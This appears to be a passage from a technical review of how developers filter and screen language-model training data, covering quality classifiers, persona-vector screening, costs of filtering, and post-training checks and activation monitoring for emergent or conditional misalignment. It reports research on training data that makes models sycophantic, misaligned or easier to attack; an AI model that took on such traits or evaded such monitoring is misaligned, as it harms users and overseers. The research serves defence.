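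For general web text, developers more often use a quality classifier. They train it to distinguish a small collection of good documents from the web at large, then keep the highest-scoring documents. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier would give a document the score

*s* = *g* / (*g* + *w*)

where *g* is how common such a document is in the good collection and *w* is how common it is on the web. A type that makes up 2% of the good collection and 0.1% of the web scores 0.95. Another that makes up 10% of both scores only 0.5, though it is five times as common in the good collection. The classifier favours text that is unlike the ordinary web.

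Filtering training data with a classifier works well in practice. In most of Nait Saada and colleagues' experiments, small models answered more of the easier ARC science questions correctly as the filter became stricter. But some of these models got worse at predicting the collection that the classifier used as its example of good text. The researchers also reasoned that training on truly cleaner text should prepare a model better even for dirtier text. This held when they deliberately corrupted text, but not when they used the classifier's ranking to decide which text was cleaner. They think the ranking depends largely on style and subject.

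*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score for educational value enough to pass a filter. A filter that judges style would probably reject most viral tweets but might accept bad reasoning in encyclopaedic prose.

### Screening with persona vectors

A developer who is worried about a particular trait can use the model's own activations to screen fine-tuning data. Runjin Chen and colleagues compare the answer *y* in the training data with the answer *y′* that the model would give to the same request *x*:

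score = *v* · (*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y′*))

Here *v* is the persona vector and *a* is the average activation over the answer. If the training answer measures 3 along an "evil" direction and the model's own answer measures 0.5, the example scores 2.5. If the model's own answer already measures 2.8, the example scores only 0.2, and training on it would change little.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Concept Influence* on sets of training examples that were half harmful and half harmless. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the trait. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions, an established method that estimates how each example affects the weights. In many of the tests, the faster method worked about as well. *DataShield* (2026) reduces the computation further by using the activation at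 the end of the prompt instead of the model's own answer. It ranked ordinary instruction data by risk, using a direction for compliance with requests. Models fine-tuned on the 1,000 riskiest examples became much easier to attack, while those fine-tuned on the 1,000 safest did not.

A developer may be able to prepare a screen for training data early in pretraining, using directions in the model's internal representations. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions found early in the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B could still steer the finished chat model, but this doesn't show that they would also rank training data accurately.

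The method can only find traits that someone has thought to measure. Before the tweet study, few developers would have thought to build a direction for answering without reasoning. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used eight persona directions to compare their two kinds of training text about false facts. Only the direction for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) separated the two kinds for every fact. For some facts, the text describing a coherent false world scored higher on the directions for evil and callousness, even though that kind of text had usually caused less misalignment.

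### What filters throw away

The simplest drawback of filtering is that it leaves less text to train on. If a classifier keeps the best 10% of a trillion tokens, 100 billion remain. At the Chinchilla study's 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with 5 billion weights, so a larger one would have to train on the same text repeatedly or use fewer tokens per weight. This is a serious problem for languages with less text online. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) reports that filtering improved results but left too little text to train a large model optimally.

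A filter can also remove knowledge that no other document contains. In Sam and colleagues' experiment, the model trained only on safe text scored 6.0% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while the model trained on the rewritten passages from the start scored 12.7%. Both scored 42.9% on ARC-Challenge. The extra rewritten text may have been better for learning facts in general, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the knowledge the filter removed.

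Wrong labels make a filter remove good text and keep bad text. O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter, which used a word list, removed 9.4% of the documents from the last stage of training. When a classifier reviewed the flagged documents, the share fell to 5.0%, so almost half of what the word list had caught was apparently harmless. Rathi and Radford found that inaccurate labels weakened their filter considerably. With enough training, they could compensate by making the filter stricter, but a stricter filter also discards more good text. When the problem is confined to a few words, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) suggests removing those words and keeping the rest of the example.

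Bad text can also be useful later, because a model may need to recognise something to refuse it. Rathi and Radford tested this by teaching their filtered models to refuse medical questions. The model trained without medical words refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

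The researchers think word-level filtering worked because the model had a simple task, distinguishing familiar text from unfamiliar text. Recognising toxicity is harder because toxic sentences consist mostly of familiar words. The filtered models were also worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer can therefore filter out a subject if the model should refuse all questions about it, but may have to leave the subject in if the model should answer some of them.

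### Health checks after training

Xing and colleagues recommend routine "cognitive health checks" for models that are in use or still learning. Their own tests of reasoning, long texts and safety are a sensible start. The evidence from other kinds of damage suggests some additions. The developer should:

- test straight after each new collection of text, and compare the result with a control
- include questions written in the style of the new text, which can reveal conditional misalignment
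- train a copy briefly on related material and test it again, because the effect of Kocyigit and Yildirim's leaked questions disappeared from the scores and returned after post-training.

Developers can also monitor the model's activations. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes how to build directions for seven traits and track them while a model trains. Thorough internal checks can take too much computing time to repeat often. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that a full set of steering tests takes about 13 hours on a graphics processor for each trait. It also describes a quicker method, which scores the model's ordinary answers to 20 to 40 prompts and correctly predicted how about nine out of ten traits would respond to steering. This method doesn't test for damage, but it suggests that developers could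 reserve the full tests for doubtful cases.

Checks for damage are most valuable when a good checkpoint exists. In the example with a recovery fraction of 20%, raising the chance of finding damage in time from 50% to 90% lowers the expected cost of training first from $1.58 million to $0.80 million, which makes it cheaper than filtering.

### Which decisions depend on representations

A developer choosing between filtering, repair and an old checkpoint usually needs only the recovery fraction for the repair it would use, measured against a control that had the same repair. If nobody plans to try another method, the cost is the same whether the missing part is erased or suppressed. The distinction also doesn't matter when deciding whether a repaired model is accurate enough for a known task.

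Other decisions depend on what the network still contains:

| Decision | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|
| What to try after a failed repair | Whether to teach lost material again, practise an ability that is still there, or remove a competing habit |
| Whether to release the weights of a model that shouldn't have some knowledge | How quickly it relearns the subject, since other people will choose the training data and the budget |
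| Whether to train a repaired model further | Whether the harmful behaviour could return when the data change |
| Whether to keep offensive text in pretraining | Whether the text helps the model to recognise and avoid such material |

Relearning tests are often a more direct way to answer these questions than probes, and O'Brien and colleagues relied on them to show how well the effects of their filtering lasted.

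Even a simple cost comparison can require this kind of evidence if the recovery fraction comes from a small trial. A developer might train a copy of the model on a sample of the new text, repair it and recover 90% of the lost performance. If damage follows the two timescales that Luo and colleagues found, repair could be far harder after a much longer run. The developer could test this by saving copies at several points in a longer trial and giving each the same repair. If the later copies recover more slowly, the 90% figure is too high for the full run.
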